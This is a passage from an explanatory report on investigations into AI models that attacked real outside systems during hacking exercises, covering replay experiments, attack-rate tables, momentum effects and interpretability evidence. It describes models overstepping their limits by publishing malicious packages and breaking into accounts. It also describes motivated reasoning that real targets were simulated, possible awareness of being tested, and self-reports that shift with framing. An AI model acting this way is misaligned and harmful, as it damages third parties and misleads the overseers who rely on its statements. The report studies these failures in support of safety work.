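A direct prohibition had much more effect than any number of facts. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%), though with so few replays the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the instruction ever failed, but they acknowledge that developers would normally put it in the system prompt or the user's message, where a model might follow it more reliably.

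The model's answers also contained bad arguments. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted them in models' answers to the question of whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted the project, although human programmers often keep such files. Another argument was the circular one that the target couldn't be an outsider because a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider.

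All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Ordinary mistakes would more likely have supported both sides, so the one-sidedness is better evidence for their view than the number of mistakes.

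### Other models and new situations

A replay starts in the middle of one attack, so it can't show how often a model would begin one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also used an evaluation with 100 invented scenarios. Each gave the model a hacking challenge, a list of permitted targets and a summary of failed attempts so far. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and whether it often continued the attack in the replays.

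| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Often continued in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Left out of the comparison |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | No |

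Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both newer than Mythos 5, hardly ever completed an attack in the new scenarios but often continued the one in the replays, probably because it was already under way. If so, the failure mode has a more specific trigger than being stuck on a hacking task, and an evaluation that always starts from a clean record would miss most of it.

The reasons models gave for not attacking also affect how to interpret these rates. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty carrying the attack out. GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring because it might well attack if the obstacles were smaller. Explanations of individual runs therefore helped predict how a rate would change under new conditions. That assumes the chains of thought were faithful, which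 Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not verify.

The newer Claude models also more often raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether later models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation, which gives Anthropic some independent evidence for the effect of training. Both explanations could be partly right.

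By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack a target it took to be real. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, but in 89% of runs Astra correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

### Similar incidents with different causes

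Anthropic had meanwhile investigated attacks by its models in its own tests. Its September 2026 assessment covers four incidents, all in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements as evidence of their beliefs.

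Three of the incidents looked alike from outside, since in each a model attacked a real system, but the replays suggested different causes.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. To test whether the model could recognise that it was on the real internet, Anthropic showed the results of its commands to fresh copies of the model, one result at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion for only 1% of its actions. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but something about the context of the incident stopped it from doing so.

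Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one in the exercise. When the researchers added clues to the transcript indicating that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Better information about authorisation would therefore help with Opus 4.7, but it made no difference for Mythos 5 in AISI's replays.

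An internal research model broke into other people's accounts, then realised that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model continued the attack on most other attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Someone reading only the original transcript might conclude that the model does the right thing once it has the facts, and even a faithful explanation of that run could not have shown how often it continues the attack.

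Anthropic attributes the incidents to two tendencies. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before. These labels are useful for comparing incidents, but they are too general to serve as conditions for failure that an overseer could check before the next task.

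One experiment came closer to a usable condition. The researchers inserted a user message near Mythos 5's harmful actions, saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took between this reminder and the action.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

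Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. A developer can repeat the limits of a task just before risky steps, instead of only at the start.

Momentum may also help explain a difference between the two investigations. In Anthropic's replays, hints that the internet was real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. When it was about to commit to its plan, the hints raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted against the target in about 45% of runs with or without them. But a single unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet reduced uploads by the original route to zero. In 22% of those runs, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. In AISI's replays, 16 clarifications had no such effect. Anthropic inserted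 its statement right before the model's next step, when the model had not yet done any harm. AISI placed its clarifications in a long summary that also described an attack in progress. Nobody has tested both arrangements on the same incident, so this explanation is only a guess.

### What internal evidence added

Anthropic also examined the models' activations, mainly with natural language autoencoders and the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Anthropic takes the evidence seriously when both tools identify the same concept.

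For Mythos 5, this evidence weakly suggested that its written statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. For the research model, it weakly suggested that the model had rationalised the evidence so that it could continue its task. Both results agree with the replays, but neither would have been convincing alone, and neither changed the overall conclusion. Anthropic trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

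That preference is a little surprising, because answers to follow-up questions were easy to influence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers told it that its reply was a private note the operators would not read. Simply asking a model why it acted is therefore a poor way to investigate an incident. The replays measure what the model does, so they don't depend on its honesty.

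Internal evidence would be most useful for determining what a model took to be true while it was acting, which is where replays are weakest. The tools for gathering that evidence are not yet reliable enough to settle the question.

### What outside investigators need

An investigator with only a transcript can reconstruct events, check the model's claims against the evidence it had seen, and look for the point where it went wrong. The transcript can't show what would have happened if one circumstance had been different, or how often the same situation would lead to the same result. To find out, someone has to run the same model again with its original settings and a realistic imitation of everything it was connected to.

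AISI had unusually good access to the models. It could run them without their hacking safeguards and read their full chains of thought. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group worked from redacted ones. But AISI had no detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model, so it could only speculate about the root cause. It suspects that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Anthropic checked its training records, which only partly fit this idea. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from training, but the rate didn't rise as training went on. It found no single root cause.

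METR is independently investigating Anthropic's four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Investigators need the additional transcripts to compare the bad runs with good ones. AISI is also giving METR its own transcripts and related access for a separate review.

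The OpenAI incident that reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, also arose from a test of hacking ability. OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research published a brief independent investigation the same month. The independent investigation covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved only one copy of Claude. Collaboration makes replays harder because changing one agent's message can alter what every other agent does next, so researchers have to simulate the whole group again to measure the effect of one change.

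### How much a few cases can show

The incidents have a clear advantage over audits of models with planted flaws because nobody designed the behaviour and the targets were real. They also revealed that Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that had what the company calls "mixed signals of simulation and realism" and lacked an intended solution within the permitted targets. It has since added one. Writing about a different set of case studies, Anthropic says such cases serve as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", which developers can use to measure similar failures.

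Investigators study only the incidents that somebody noticed. AISI found its case because of unusual data transfers, and a quieter attack might have escaped attention. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is reassuring about attacks over the internet, but the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed misbehavior that didn't involve the internet. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would not give a failure rate either, because the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone in most of those transcripts.

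Developers also report many of the incidents themselves and decide how to describe them. Anthropic's first explanation made its model look better than the corrected one did, though the company attributes the error to haste and corrected it within six weeks. AISI's parallel investigation of Mythos 5 is valuable partly because it reached a similar conclusion about biased reasoning from a different incident.

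The rates from replays are also less general than they look. In a simulation based on its own incident, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. The researchers used different scenarios and counted different actions, so the figures don't contradict each other, but neither is a general rate at which these models attack outsiders. Both investigations found Mythos 5 the worst of the models they tested, and a ranking like this is more likely to hold in new situations than any single percentage.

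Replays of a real incident have to take place in a simulation, and the models sometimes notice. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing those results as harmless, because Mythos 5 also stated that a real person was simulated. They also cite an OpenAI report in which models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real.
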